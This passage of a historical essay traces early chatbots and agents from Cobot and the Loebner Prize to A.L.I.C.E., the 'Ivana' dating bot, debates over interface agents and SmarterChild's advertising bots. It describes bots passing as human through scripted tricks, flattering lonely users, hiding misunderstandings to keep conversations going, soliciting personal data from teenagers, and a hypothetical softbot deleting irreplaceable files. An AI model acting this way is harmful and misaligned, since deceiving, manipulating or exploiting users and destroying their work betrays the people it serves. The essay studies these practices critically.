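At first Cobot rarely spoke unless someone addressed it. In May 2000 the team began letting it act unprompted and used reinforcement learning to teach it what residents liked. In this method, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring higher numerical rewards. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two residents to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call". In this local game, someone announces, for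 instance, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in.

Residents trained Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also treated a hug as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment. It learned a separate policy for each resident. Each policy set how likely Cobot was to take each action, and could vary with what was happening in the room. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies of everyone present. The researchers chose this design partly because they expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and did not want them to control Cobot.

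In their 2001 paper *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report the results of the first five months. Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and got feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 responded 20 times or fewer. For most people Cobot learned almost nothing, and it kept choosing almost evenly among its actions, each with a probability of about 0.11.

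Cobot learned much more from the few users who kept giving it feedback. "User M" gave feedback 594 times and loved roll calls, so Cobot's policy for M chose roll calls with a probability of 0.99. "User S", who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the probability of those comments rose to 0.38. When either user came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's tastes, and shifted back when they left. "User P" followed Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there.

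The researchers argued that Cobot had learned successfully even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally indicate failure. They said that people's tastes changed as the novelty wore off and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. M and S both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was matching their preferences closely. Rewards and punishments declined together, so people were probably not becoming more hostile. But they may also have given less feedback because they were bored with Cobot or with training it, and the logs don't show whether they were bored or content.

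### Whether training on approval seemed dangerous

In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) list many difficulties with learning from people. Users disagreed with each other, changed their minds, misunderstood what their rewards did and gave too few of them. The researchers also worried that Cobot would annoy residents, who had little patience with noisy bots, so they tested it in a private room first and adjusted how often it spoke.

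Isbell and colleagues did not warn that users might reward Cobot for behavior that was bad for them. They wrote that Cobot did its best to "please" its dedicated trainers, and they counted this as a success. In the first Cobot paper, they had said that Cobot should change its environment "without degrading it", but the only signal it learned from was approval. They recognized that average reward was a poor measure of performance because it could fall while users were happy, but they did not discuss whether it could rise while users were being harmed.

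The builders had little reason to think about this. Cobot's nine actions were mostly harmless, and the worst that User M's training could produce was a tedious number of roll calls. Cobot could not praise a bad plan or agree with a false belief, as language models trained on people's ratings sometimes do. It also kept separate policies for different residents and took the tastes of others in the room into account, so M could not impose roll calls on a crowd. That safeguard did nothing when Cobot was alone with one person, as it was when User P trained it at home.

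## The Loebner Prize, a contest that rewarded passing as human, 1991 to 2009

The Loebner Prize paid programmers to make a machine seem human. Hugh Loebner, who had a doctorate in sociology and owned a factory that made brass rails and illuminated disco floors, created the prize in 1989. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) lists three awards: $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, $25,000 for passing a limited one, and $2,000 each year for the best program entered, regardless of quality. The psychologist Robert Epstein directed the first contest, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee that wrote its rules.

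### The 1991 contest

The committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Each program and each hidden person had a single topic. The judges had to keep to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Shieber, who was a referee, recalls a suggestion that judges should ask only what they might ask a stranger in the next seat on a plane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" would be fair, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" would be a trick. The organisers found the ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science.

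The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Six programs and four people were supposed to take part, but faulty equipment reduced the number of people to two and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The programs' topics included dry martinis, burgundy wines and problems in relationships. The two people, who talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing, got the best average ranks. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came next and won $1,500.

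Each judge also drew a line through the ranking to separate the people from the machines. Five of the ten put Weintraub's program on the human side. Two did the same for an entry by Kenneth Colby, and one for a program that played a seven-year-old. In all, the judges mistook a program for a person in 8 out of 60 cases. By Shieber's count, three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert, for a computer (Epstein counted two). At least one did so because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than any human could.

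These scores probably overstate how human the programs seemed. The judges knew that people were operating at least two of the terminals, and after the breakdown there were exactly two. A judge who mistook Clay for a machine therefore had to mistake a machine for a person. Epstein answered that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above one or both of the people.

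The ban on trickery may have mattered more. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, or ask the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

### The entrants' tricks

Weintraub's program mostly echoed the judge, much as ELIZA had done. When a judge typed, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", the program put the whole sentence, including "aren't you", inside a question. This would have looked like a fault in a conversation about burgundy, but in a whimsical conversation it could pass for a joke, just as PARRY's evasions could pass for paranoia. Shieber thought Weintraub had found an elegant loophole and deserved to win. Weintraub won again in 1992, with the topic "men vs. women", and took four of the first five contests.

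Thomas Whalen won in 1994, while topics were still restricted, with a program built to answer questions on one subject. For 1995 the organisers dropped the restriction, which Loebner (2003) called "horrible", and Whalen tried a life story instead. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) describes Whalen's character, a university cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, which explained why he knew nothing about books, newspapers or evening television. The cleaner soon told the judge that he was in trouble at work because his boss thought he had stolen a radio. Whalen had written answers to questions about the theft and hoped that judges would get interested and ask them. But judges preferred to bring up other subjects, and the cleaner often answered "Huh?" or "Beats me". Whalen lost to Weintraub and concluded that judges forgave an irrelevant reply more readily than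 an admission of ignorance.

Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, studied the transcripts of all the earlier contests before building a program called HeX. He allowed himself one month, February 1996, because he thought that if a month's work could win, there was something wrong with the contest. He found that the surest sign of a program was that it repeated itself word for word, so HeX never used the same stored reply twice. For each sentence the judge typed, it tried several methods in order:

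1. It looked for keywords that matched a stored reply.
2. If it found none, it checked for tricks that judges often used, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It then generated a sentence with MegaHAL, Hutchens's program based on word statistics, and used the result only if it met certain standards, such as containing at least two keywords.
4. If that failed too, it put the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates. "What is a glooble?" might get the answer "I don't know what a glooble is".

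HeX could also change the subject to one Hutchens had prepared, or accuse the judge of bad grammar. Its persona was Hutchens himself, a man from Perth who complained about the cold. He made it rude after reading an article by one of the hidden people in the 1994 contest, who believed that being irritable and obnoxious had helped him be judged the most human.

Judges could watch each message appear as the other party typed it, so Hutchens also had to simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. Another entrant had made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. Organisers later regulated typing speed, and *Human-Computer Conversation* mentions that the rules were complex. It also mentions an Australian entry that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the web to call for rescue.

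Hutchens won in 1996. The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* cites his win and his opinion that fooling people is a poor test of intelligence. Most of the tricks gave the judge a reason to excuse the program's failures or fewer chances to notice them, without making the program better at conversation.

### The quarrel over the prize

In his 1994 article, Shieber argued that a technology prize works only if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what engineers can already do. His model was the Kremer prize, offered in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. The necessary science already existed, and a team won the prize in 1977. For contrast, he imagined a yearly prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner would put springs on his shoes, and everyone else would spend the next year on bigger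 springs, because nobody could invent the wing in a year. Shieber thought the Loebner Prize rewarded the same kind of shortcut, and that two foundations had wasted $80,000 on the first contest. He wanted a committee to award a prize for important discoveries instead, and only when a discovery deserved it.

Loebner's reply, *Why a Loebner Prize*, said that scientists and philosophers had discussed Turing's test for decades without anyone trying it. He also hoped to speed up AI, since his ideal was "total unemployment", with machines doing all the work. He argued that a guaranteed prize every year would draw people in, and that the weakness of the early winners would encourage others to enter.

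Loebner was right that the contest would attract newcomers. Richard Wallace, who created A.L.I.C.E., told Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that it had "certainly motivated" him. But the 1995 entries bore out Shieber's prediction about what they would build, working much as ELIZA had thirty years earlier. Today's large language models came out of machine learning research unconnected to the prize.

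Dennett tried to rescue the contest by adding a qualifying round of harder exercises, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Loebner refused, and Dennett and his committee resigned. Dennett later wrote that passing the Turing test took "too much Disney and not enough science" to interest the best laboratories. After the committee left, Loebner decided that the winner of the top prize must also handle sound and pictures. He recalled in *Re: Turing Test question* (2001) that this decision set off "a fire storm of protest". Hutchens complained that the new requirement made the $100,000 impossible to win.

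In 1995 Marvin Minsky offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner reasoned that he would stop only when somebody won the top prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100. He issued a press release naming Minsky as a co-sponsor, and was still calling him one in 2003.

Nearly all of this was about wasted money and effort and the reputation of AI, but Shieber did mention deception. He noted a newspaper's report that Weizenbaum, who sat on the prize committee, was "disturbed" by how easily the programs fooled people. He complained about headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel", and recorded that Weintraub had advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue. When Dennett suggested the contest might at least teach something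 about social psychology, Shieber said it would be disturbing if the prize were really an experiment on "unwitting and unconsenting adults", though he thought this unlikely.

Of these objections, only Weizenbaum's was clearly about the people being fooled, and Shieber quotes only one word of it. The judges needed little protection, since they knew that some of the terminals were machines and had agreed to guess which. But anyone could use the winning methods on people who had not agreed to a game, and Shieber, Loebner and Minsky were not arguing about that.

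### A.L.I.C.E. and long conversations

Wallace put A.L.I.C.E. on the web in November 1995 and won the contest with it in 2000, 2001 and 2004. He wrote its rules in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which he gave away so that anyone could write a bot. AIML matches patterns and can also reduce many wordings to one. For example, a rule turns "Do you know who Socrates is?" into "Who is Socrates?", so the author writes only one answer. It also lets a bot take its own last remark into account, so the bot can interpret "yes" according to what it has just asked.

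Wallace was unusually frank about deception. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, he traces a history of fakery in AI back to an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. He named his first prototype PNAMBIC, after the line in *The Wizard of Oz* about paying no attention to the man behind the curtain, and thought A.L.I.C.E. might be the first AI technology to embrace this tradition of fakery openly. He had little patience with Weizenbaum's alarm about ELIZA, which he compared to a Western doctor's disapproval of herbal medicine.

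Yet A.L.I.C.E. gave more honest answers than Julia about what it was. If a user asked whether it was a person or a machine, it answered "machine", and it told one user that it looked like an electronic brain. These answers helped only people who thought to ask. The New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002), a profile of Wallace, reported that users who came across A.L.I.C.E. without knowing what it was had always assumed it was human.

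Wallace measured his progress partly by how long people kept talking. He told an interviewer in 2001 that A.L.I.C.E.'s content came directly from trying to maximise the length of its conversations. According to the New York Times, the average conversation had grown from three or four exchanges to 20, and some users chatted for hours and came back repeatedly. Wallace watched the conversations on his screen every morning, and some contained intimate details of people's lives. He could not tell from length alone whether a user was having fun, was lonely or was trying to catch the program out.

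One of Wallace's rules shows how a reply could keep a conversation going without helping the user. If a user typed "I need help" followed by anything, A.L.I.C.E. asked, "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" Wallace was pleased that this worked equally well for "I need help installing Linux" and "I need help with my marriage". He explained that the user would then write something clearer and would at least have the impression of being understood. He did not go on to consider what happened to the person who wanted help with a marriage, for whom A.L.I.C.E. had no advice.

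Wallace saw a danger in letting a bot learn directly from the public. Many users deliberately fed A.L.I.C.E. false information, and he compared a bot without a human editor to a child sent out to learn language "on the street". He was less worried about what a bot might do to its users. He recommended leading questions to collect "a lot of personal information", and A.L.I.C.E.'s stock lines included "What is your real name?" and "Where are you located?", even though he knew many of its users were under 18.

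Tracy Quan, a novelist who had been both a judge and a hidden human in the contest, told Salon that she liked talking to bots because they were good for her vanity. They seemed interested in everything she said, and one was "like a flattering boyfriend". Salon's writer predicted that such programs would make a lot of money in pornography and video games long before they could pass the Turing test. Quan and the writer had described a flattering machine and a commercial reason to build it, but both treated the subject as comedy and neither mentioned any harm. The contest's own values changed little. Wilcox and Wilcox, who built later winners, still described a chatbot's task in *Making it Real* (2013) as creating the illusion of someone who understands and cares.

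### Epstein and Ivana

Robert Epstein knew all these tricks. In *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007), he describes meeting a woman he calls Ivana through an online dating service. He later told Radiolab (2011) that this was in "2006, maybe", after his divorce. According to her profile, she lived near him in California, but she soon admitted that she lived in Russia. Her English was poor and her emails were affectionate, and he kept writing.

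After two months Epstein began to feel uneasy. Ivana never telephoned and was vague about meeting. She wrote constantly about her mother and her friends but never about films, books or politics, and she ignored a remark he made about Vladimir Putin. In January she mentioned a walk in the park. Epstein looked up the weather in her city, found that it had been snowing heavily at 12 degrees Fahrenheit, and asked her about it. She ignored the question. Finally he sent her a line of random letters, signed with love, and she replied with another long message about her mother. He concluded that he had spent nearly four months writing to a chatbot.

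The gibberish test was the one Weintraub had suggested in 1991 and the contest's rules had banned. It showed that nobody was reading Epstein's emails carefully, but it did not quite prove that Ivana was a program, because a person sending the same prepared letters to many men could also have ignored the gibberish. Epstein never identified the author, and his description of a smug programmer in Europe or Russia who improved Ivana every day is a guess. He does not mention Ivana asking him for money.

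In either case, the deception used methods that Loebner Prize entrants had tried. Ivana's bad English excused her odd replies, much as the cleaner's lack of education had excused his, and her narrow range of subjects kept the conversation to topics that had been prepared for. Epstein's expertise did not help him until he became suspicious, and he admitted that he had wanted to believe a beautiful young woman cared about him. Unlike a contest judge, he had no reason to suppose that one of his correspondents was a machine.

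Security firms warned that year about CyberLover, a bot they said flirted with people online to harvest their personal data. Hobbyists had all the techniques such a bot would have needed. A.L.I.C.E. already asked users for their real names and locations, and a thief would only have to save the answers and misuse them.

Epstein's checks would be much less useful now. A current language model can discuss Putin, keep its story consistent with the weather and ask why someone has sent it a line of random letters. Deni Ellis Béchard, a former technology writer at *Scientific American*, warns that when people use AI to write their dating messages, their matches may fall for the AI and not for them. A fraudster could use the same tools to write fluent, attentive letters to many people at once, without the broken English and ignored questions that gave Ivana away.

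## Believable characters and the argument over software that acts like a person, 1992 to 2000

While Loebner Prize entrants wanted a judge to mistake a program for a person, Joseph Bates, who led the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted audiences to care about characters they knew were artificial. Mateas, a member of the group, pointed out that people watching a play get involved with characters they know are not real. But in the same years companies began adding characters to office software, whose users, unlike a theater audience, had not come to watch characters, and researchers argued about whether a program should act like a person at all.

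### The woggles

In *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994), Bates borrowed his goal from the Disney animators of the 1930s, whose drawings seemed to think and to act "of their own volition". He thought a computer character needed above all to show emotion clearly and at the right moment to give an audience the same illusion of life.

The group's early characters were poor at language, so the most convincing ones were animals, such as a cat named Lyotard that might become friendly if a player fed it. Mateas noted that people forgive a virtual pet's odd behaviour because they do not always know what real animals are doing.

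The best-known Oz characters were the woggles, three animated creatures named Bear, Wolf and Shrimp that jumped, slid and changed shape. The group first showed them at an AI conference's art exhibition in 1992, where visitors could join them by steering a fourth woggle with a mouse. As Bates, Altucher and colleagues explain in *Edge of Intention*, each woggle had a set of goals, and the program generated emotions by checking events against those goals. Success produced happiness, failure sadness, and the prospect of failure fear. The program added anger if it judged that another creature was to blame, and gratitude if another creature had helped. Anger and gratitude gradually changed how much the woggle "liked" that creature, and its emotions influenced what it did next.

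A visitor could puff up the fourth woggle in front of another to threaten it. Visitors who did this often generally provoked fear and dislike, while gentle visitors made friends. Unlike ELIZA or A.L.I.C.E., a woggle therefore had wants and a lasting attitude to the visitor, at least in the sense that stored values steered its behaviour.

### Consenting to an illusion

Bates and his colleagues judged a character by its effect on the audience because they saw it as an artist's work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art* (Bates, 1993), Bates wrote that an interactive work has to make choices that an artist would normally make with great care, and so serves as the artist's "emissary". The work should then be judged by whether it conveys the artist's intention to the audience.

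The visitors had come to an exhibition and knew that a computer controlled what they saw, so they had consented to the illusion. But Bates and colleagues did not want them to be entirely comfortable with it. The group wrote that they were trying to build "suitably confusing creatures" because judging whether a machine has feelings might one day be a practical problem, and they wanted people to start thinking about it early. They considered it a success when visitors asked, "What happens when you turn them off?" The group was right that people would come to ask this seriously, but did not discuss what might happen to someone who became attached to a character and worried about the answer.

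Bates also mentioned creatures "with whom you want to share some of your life", such as a companion or a social pet. Mateas wrote that Oz characters were usually meant for intense encounters within a story, and contrasted them with virtual pets, which people interact with repeatedly over a long time. He used the Tamagotchi, a key-ring toy that "died" if its owner neglected it, to illustrate the emotional pull of a simple creature. Office workers in Japan took theirs to work and looked after them all day.

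Aylett, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Conversational Agents: Trust, Deception and the Suspension of Disbelief*, explain the limits of the artists' defence. They accept an illusion if it is "licensed by context". Asking an actor to appear in a play is fine, they argue, but asking the actor to pretend to be someone's close friend at a real party is different. They were designing a storytelling character for people with Alzheimer's disease, and they worry that a user with dementia may start out playing along and later come to believe in the character. The defence therefore works only if users know the character is fictional and can keep that in mind. It also does not justify a company using a pretend friend to get something real, such as money or secrets.

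### Politeness to a computer

The defence also assumes that people choose to play along. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University found that people often treat computers socially without meaning to. In one experiment, students studied facts with a tutoring program and took a test, and the computer then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the program on the same computer and others on a different one. Those using the same computer gave it better ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks for their opinion. The program had no face, and the students, who were used to computers, said they would never be polite to one.

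In another experiment, people rated a tutoring program as better informed about love and relationships when it had a female voice than when it had a male one. Reeves and Nass collected such results in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. The experiments were short and many of the subjects were students, so the results are weak evidence about long-term attachment. But they suggest that people will react to a machine as they would to a person even when told it is a machine.

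Mateas drew practical advice from this work. He reasoned that if users see a personality in every program, most programs have an accidental one, and designers should learn to create it deliberately. The *Stanford Avatar Study*, which makes a commercial case for online characters, stated that "Social responses to interactive media are inevitable" and listed making these responses explicit as the first benefit of characters. It also advertised that a company could guide conversations "in planned directions". But a plain computer does not need a character just because people already respond to it socially. The finding could just as well be a reason for restraint, because a seller can exploit a reaction that people cannot help.

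### Bob and the paperclip

Reeves and Nass advised Microsoft on Bob, a 1995 program that replaced the usual Windows screen with a cartoon house, where characters such as a dog named Rover offered help. It sold badly, and Microsoft soon dropped it. The company tried again with the assistant in Office 97, usually an animated paperclip. Pattie Maes, who ran a software research group at the MIT Media Lab, told the online magazine Edge that the assistant monitored what users were doing, compared this with typical sequences of actions and offered relevant help. Many users hated it, especially the way it interrupted to say that they seemed to be writing a letter. In 2001 Microsoft released a version of Office with the assistant turned off by default.

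The anger at the paperclip fits Reeves and Nass's theory quite well, since people would also dislike a human assistant who kept interrupting with an offer they had already refused. Critics instead concluded that people did not want characters in their tools. The anger counts more heavily against the commercial advice, because a character gave users someone to be annoyed with.

### Shneiderman and Maes on who is in control

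Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated Maes at two conferences in 1997. In the published version, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he argued for "direct manipulation", in which users point at what they want, see the effect at once and can undo it. In one example, thousands of films appear as dots arranged by year and popularity. The user moves sliders to remove films that are too long or of the wrong kind, and titles appear when fewer than 25 films are left.

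Maes thought users had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. Her software agents learned a user's interests and acted without waiting for orders. In one experimental system, a user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and accepting no less than $9, and the agent would do the bargaining.

Shneiderman objected that humanlike software misleads designers and is hard to predict. He also said it deceives users, makes them anxious and leaves them with less control and less sense of responsibility. He called Bob "a failed product" and quoted Maes's own earlier forecast that "agents will appear as living entities on the screen". Maes replied that the forecast was about separate research on characters for virtual worlds, and she agreed that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible. She did not defend the position on faces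 and personalities that Shneiderman was attacking, and nobody from the Oz Project was on the stage.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed more about responsibility. Shneiderman complained that newspapers blamed "the computer" for failures that programmers or operators had caused, and thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged this. Maes answered that people should take responsibility for their agents, as they should for any other software. That is reasonable when a user sets a bad price for a CD, but less so when the user could not have known what the agent would do. A colleague once photographed one of the debates with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent, and almost all the pictures were blurred. Shneiderman blamed the colleague, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer.

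In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes predicted that people would ask who was responsible if, for example, an agent bought something its user did not want. When Rogers called her again some three decades later, Maes was still optimistic about agents but said that "extremely naive" engineers were neglecting how people use them, and that users trusted the agents' answers too much.

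In 1997, an audience member cited the Stanford research and said that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from treating it as human. Shneiderman replied that speaking uses short-term memory that people need for solving problems. Maes said that speech systems often could not understand her accent. Neither addressed people's tendency to treat the computer as human. Shneiderman also predicted that the social interface would not be the future of computing, but the popularity of chatbots shows he was wrong. His other objections matter more as a result, because a widely used interface can deceive more people.

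Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, later proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation. Maes had suggested much the same during the debate when she proposed an agent that would highlight promising films on Shneiderman's display.

### Lanier's objection to agents without faces

Jaron Lanier, known for his work on virtual reality, thought agents were "both wrong and evil" even without a face. In his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*, he argued that an agent and an ordinary filtering program may do the same thing. He thought the difference was in the user's mind, writing, "You change yourself in order to make the agent look smart."

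Lanier described this as a series of steps. People defer to a program because it is supposed to be clever, and begin to think of it as a person. They then start to see themselves as being like the computer, and limit themselves to the categories it can handle. He thought agents made this worse because an agent stores a model of its user, and the user drifts towards behaviour that fits the model. He gave the example of people who contorted themselves to take simple notes on the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. In *My Problem with Agents*, he added that many people already arranged their lives to look good in the crude databases used to calculate credit ratings.

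Lanier saw the same flaw in the Turing test. If a judge can no longer tell a person from a machine, the machine may have become smarter or the judge less discerning, and the test cannot show which. He also warned that if people saw the world through agents, advertisers would learn to bribe, hack or attract the agents, and anyone without inside knowledge of how the agents choose would become invisible.

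Maes accepted part of this. She told the 1997 audience that someone who leaves the car to a mechanic will not learn to fix cars, but can learn something else instead. In the Edge interview she borrowed the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that "every extension of ourselves is an amputation", and gave the pocket calculator as an example. She was happy to stop checking whether there was milk in the fridge, but she saw a danger in letting an agent choose the news, because the selection could narrow until the user read only one type of story. Her group's solution was an agent that highlighted articles in the full newspaper without removing any.

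Highlighting is a good remedy for a narrow selection, but it does not answer Lanier's main charge, that people would become more predictable to suit the agent. In an online discussion for the Ars Electronica festival, Maes wrote that agents automate only the more predictable parts of a person's behaviour and are "assistive technology, not simulation". Settling the question would have required comparing people's habits before and after they used an agent, and neither Maes nor Lanier offered such evidence.

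Lanier and Maes were closer on design than their language suggests. Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit the agent's profile of them, although he thought it would then stop being an agent. Maes recommended showing users that profile. They differed more over what companies would do. When the Edge interviewer predicted that companies would run the agents and sell what they learned, Maes pointed to a proposed technical standard under which websites would have to ask users for each piece of personal data. The standard would work only if companies that profited from the data were willing to follow it.

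### A critic inside the Oz Project

Phoebe Sengers, who had helped to build the woggles, criticised the field in her doctoral thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (Sengers, 1998). Programmers built characters from separate, largely unrelated behaviours. This kept the code understandable, but Sengers argued that it destroyed the impression of a single living creature. She proposed treating an agent as a message from its designer to an audience, and adding transitions between behaviours so that people could follow a story. She planned a study with users, but it never took place.

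Thinking of an agent as a message draws attention to its sender, which could have supported Shneiderman's argument about responsibility, but Sengers used the idea mainly to make characters appear more alive. She also explained why outside criticism had so little effect on AI. Scholars in the humanities objected to the field's military and business funding and to its narrow idea of what a person is, but in terms that AI researchers could not understand or use. Researchers often dismissed these concerns as silly.

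### Rules against harmful side effects

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington worried about what an agent might do to a user's files. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), they imagined telling a software robot, or "softbot", to free disk space, which it did by deleting irreplaceable documents. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them safe. Their title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being.

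They proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule sets a condition that the agent must not violate at any step of its plan, such as that every file must either exist on the disk or have a copy on tape. The agent need not repair violations that existed before it started. A "restore" rule is weaker and requires only that the agent tidy up by the end, for instance by compressing files again after reading them. The user's orders override a restore rule but not a dont-disturb rule.

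Before adding an action to its plan, the softbot checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb rule. If deleting a paper would break the backup rule, it can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free the space. If neither works, it must refuse the order. Unlike Shneiderman, who wanted people to stay in charge of their software, Weld and Etzioni wanted software that would sometimes disobey its users. They were more cautious about having an agent stop people from harming themselves, which they guessed users would find "extremely annoying", and users of the paperclip soon felt that way about much milder interference.

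This worry is different from the one about personas. A softbot with no name, face or conversation can destroy a year's work, and disclosing that it is a machine would not prevent this. A chatbot that only prints text could follow every rule about files and still persuade a lonely user that it loved them. To forbid that with a dont-disturb rule, a programmer would have to specify which of the user's beliefs and feelings the program must leave alone, and the program would have to predict how each sentence would affect them. Weld and Etzioni's method assumed that the agent had complete information about the starting situation, could predict the result of every action and was the only cause of change. They admitted these assumptions were too strong even for files and robots, and no program could meet them for a person's mind.

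## SmarterChild and ELLEgirlBuddy, chatbots that befriended teenagers for advertisers, 2001 to 2007

Jaron Lanier had expected advertisers to bribe or hack the software agents that people relied on. ActiveBuddy, the company behind SmarterChild, offered advertisers the simpler option of having their own agents. From 2001 it supplied instant-messaging bots to record labels, a film studio, a teen magazine and a cracker company. Teenagers were among the most enthusiastic users, and the magazine wanted them to think of its bot as a friend.

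### How the bots worked

Instant-messaging programs let users exchange typed messages with friends on a "buddy list", and anyone who added SmarterChild to the list could write to it in the same way. Timothy Kay, the co-founder who programmed the first version, wanted people to be able to ask a computer for share prices, sports scores or the weather in ordinary language. As Hsu explains, SmarterChild searched each message for keywords, stored details such as the user's name, and asked a question when a word was ambiguous. For example, it might ask a user who typed "Java" whether that meant the coffee, the island or the programming language. If it failed to interpret a message, it could turn the user's words into a question, as ELIZA had done.

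The engineers created a simple scripting language so that non-programmers could write the replies. Much of the work was guessing what users would type. *Virtual Elves*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, describes how an agency used ActiveBuddy's technology to write RecipeBuddie, a cooking bot for Keebler, a cracker maker owned by Kellogg's. The script had to treat "I hate onions" and "No onions for me" as the same remark. The agency produced about 2,000 pieces of dialogue in eight weeks.

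Kay had planned an information service, but ActiveBuddy found that 97 percent of SmarterChild's users, many of them teenagers, were just chatting for fun, which the company called "inane chat". Hsu does not explain how the company arrived at this number, and some of these users probably looked up a score now and then. Still, the company adapted the bot to them. Chris Bray, its vice president of application development, said in a radio interview published by WNYC Studios that the bots originally admitted when they did not understand a message. Because the young audience was used to chatting, the writers began to replace these admissions with replies that would "keep a conversation going". ActiveBuddy thus had a commercial reason to hide its bots' misunderstandings, whereas Weizenbaum had wanted ELIZA's successor to show users where it had misunderstood them.

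Users also liked to swear at SmarterChild. The rock musician on the writing staff spent a weekend preparing answers such as "are all humans so rude?", and these answers helped make the bot popular. Too much swearing put the user into what Bray called an "apology loop", in which the bot was useless until the user apologized. People then made a game of tricking it into accepting a false apology.

### How many people used SmarterChild

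Figures for SmarterChild's audience differ widely. *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM* (Woods, 2002) reported 8 million screen names by May 2002, less than a year after launch, with more than a million users a week and over 4.5 million messages a day. Hsu gives more than 17 million users and 1 billion queries a month at the bot's height, and credits both numbers to Shawn Carolan, an investor in the voice assistant Siri. *Early AI chatbot*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, puts the peak at over 250,000 users a day.

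Both user totals can be right, because SmarterChild ran for years after May 2002 and could have grown from 8 million to 17 million. Either total may exceed the number of people, since one teenager could have several screen names. In 2002, only about one in eight of the screen names was active in a given week.

The figure of a billion queries a month is harder to believe. It equals about 33 million a day, seven times the company's own figure for 2002, or more than 130 messages from each of 250,000 daily users. People who used another ActiveBuddy bot, LindsayBuddy, sent about 21 messages a visit. At that rate, 250,000 daily visits would produce about 5 million messages, close to what the company reported. Carolan was citing SmarterChild as proof that people wanted chatbots, so a higher number helped his argument.

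In July 2002 ActiveBuddy removed SmarterChild from AOL's messaging service, where most of its users were. Stephen Klein, by then the chief executive, told Woods that the bot had been a demonstration and became a distraction. Staff had to monitor it, and it drew far more users than the bots clients were paying for. He said a company whose public demonstration attracts 8 million users has "a responsibility" to them. He seems to have meant mainly the work of running a public service, which was not the company's business. In 2023 the co-founder Robert Hoffer said SmarterChild had "sort of opened the Pandora's Box" and that he felt some responsibility to tell the world about the bad as well as the good.

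### Selling through a buddy

Peter Levitan, ActiveBuddy's first chief executive, told MediaPost in 2001 that "you can have a conversation with a brand." The company's first client, Capitol Records, used a bot called GooglyMinotaur to promote a Radiohead album. Guernsey's *I.M. Can't Keep It Real* reported that the bot had scripted responses to about 5,000 questions, and that a 13-year-old who already had 92 real people on his buddy list thought it "a really cool idea". But keen teenage users warned that companies should contact them only by invitation.

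Warner Bros. Records wanted to make an unknown 14-year-old singer, Lindsay Pagano, famous before her first album came out. MarketingSherpa's *Teens Send 25 Million Messages to Warner Bros. Records* (2001) describes the label's chatbot, LindsayBuddy, which offered horoscopes and hangman, talked about "my friend Lindsay" and asked users if they would like to buy her single. ActiveBuddy's writers wrote its messages with teenage spelling. In 60 days, 430,000 people added the bot to their lists and exchanged 25.6 million messages with it. The label had promoted it partly by asking ActiveBuddy to mention it to SmarterChild's users.

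ActiveBuddy also sold advertising space in SmarterChild's own conversations. Users had added the bot to their buddy lists as an information service, and in September 2001 it began sending them a link to a Cheez-It crackers competition. *Keebler Catches IM Marketing Fever* (Naraine, 2001) reported that 6.5 percent clicked on it.

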